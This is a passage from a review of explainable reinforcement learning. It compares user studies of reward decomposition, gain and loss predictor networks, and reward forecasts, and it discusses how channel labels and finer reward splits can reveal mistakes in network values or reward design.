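| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Summary of the car's behaviour only | 31% |
| Videos of the alternative | 42% |
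| Reward bars | 45% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% |

A second experiment with 49 people gave almost the same results for the last three, but 26 of the 49 ranked the combination as their least favourite. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several other projects that combine reward decomposition with another method.

### A gain predictor and a loss predictor

The studies above used several named rewards. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing two channels against a single value. They trained two extra networks beside the agent, one on its positive rewards and one on its negative rewards, without changing the agent or its choices. Their program turned the networks' values into sentences, for example that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue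 obstacles, so going up "feels safer".

In the experiment, 81 people saw three maps and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The first prediction was always wrong by design, so that people had something to learn. The results for the other two were:

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentences based on two predictors | 85.7% |
| Average value of each path | 66.7% |
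| Map of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The comparison also changed more than the number of channels, since the sentences named the dangerous objects while people in the single-value group saw two numbers, such as 9.85 and 9.69. Such sentences might have helped just as much if they had been generated from a single value.

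The loss predictor learns the size of the worst punishment within reach, so it is the same as MaxPain's loss channel except for the sign. When the researchers subtracted its values from the gain predictor's and picked the action with the highest result, they matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. The backup may not be the only reason for the mismatch, because the predictors had a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent had 0.99. An obstacle ten discounted steps away keeps 90% of its weight for the agent but only 0.1% for the predictors.

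In a second, more complex game, the predictors learned on-policy from the agent's own runs and used the agent's discount factor. Their combined values differed from the agent's by only about 3%. Both the game and the measure differ from the earlier ones, but one would expect a small difference when the predictors and the agent evaluate the same policy.

### Recent results

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from showing people an agent's future rewards. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four goals and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when shown videos of similar moments from training, but only 35% of the time when shown a forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps.

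The forecast mainly helped with one goal, losing a life as quickly as possible, which people identified about half the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy was about 30%. The forecast divided rewards by time, not by type, so this was not a test of reward decomposition. But the result suggests that people can easily use the difference between a gain and a loss, though they cannot work out from it which gain the agent is pursuing.

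People's ratings were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. They rated a written description of the agent's next action almost as highly as the videos, although it led to correct answers only 29% of the time. This is a reason for caution about *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. In that study, explaining why an agent did one thing instead of another increased people's trust and how well they said they understood it. The paper warns that providing explanations carries some risk, and recommends letting users name the alternative they had in mind.

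### What a label leaves out

A label such as "pain" describes the rewards a channel learned from, and the channel's network may predict values that don't match it. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that one agent's network for the speed penalty predicted large positive values, although a penalty can never be positive. They traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network during training, which had produced small positive values early on that the value backups then amplified.

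Separate channels make this kind of error easy to spot, because a Q− above zero must be wrong. Other errors don't produce an impossible value. If every obstacle in training was blue, for example, the loss network might respond to the colour, and would then miss a red obstacle and react to a harmless blue object. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, similarly criticise the use of saliency maps. They found that researchers often drew subjective, unfalsifiable conclusions from the maps, and proposed testing such conclusions by changing the game. A designer could test a loss channel the same way, by repainting or removing an obstacle and checking whether Q− changes as the label implies.

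The labels may not come from the designer. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the code of a reward function, split the function into parts and name each one. A designer can check that the parts add up to the original reward, but this does not show that each name fits its formula.

### Two channels or one for each outcome

Gains and losses are also broad categories. In the street and park example, Q− is −14 for the street and −11 for the park. The street has 7 points more in collision penalties but 4 points less in battery and noise penalties, so the totals differ by only 3. Someone who cares mainly about collisions would need a separate value for them.

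Finer divisions can also reveal mistakes in the reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight parts, including four hints that designers added to speed up learning. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the hints about speed and distance from the landing pad determined almost every choice. A single loss channel would have mixed the speed penalty with the crash penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise use separate values to find out why an agent is failing to learn.

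More channels give people more to read, as Anderson and colleagues' participants found, but a designer can add named parts together for a summary and still look up the details. The designer cannot recover those parts from an agent that learned only Q+ and Q−. The named parts also have to include every important penalty. In both studies of simulated cars, the bars covered changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but not the collision penalty, so people could not tell from the bars whether a car had changed lanes for the reward or to avoid a crash.
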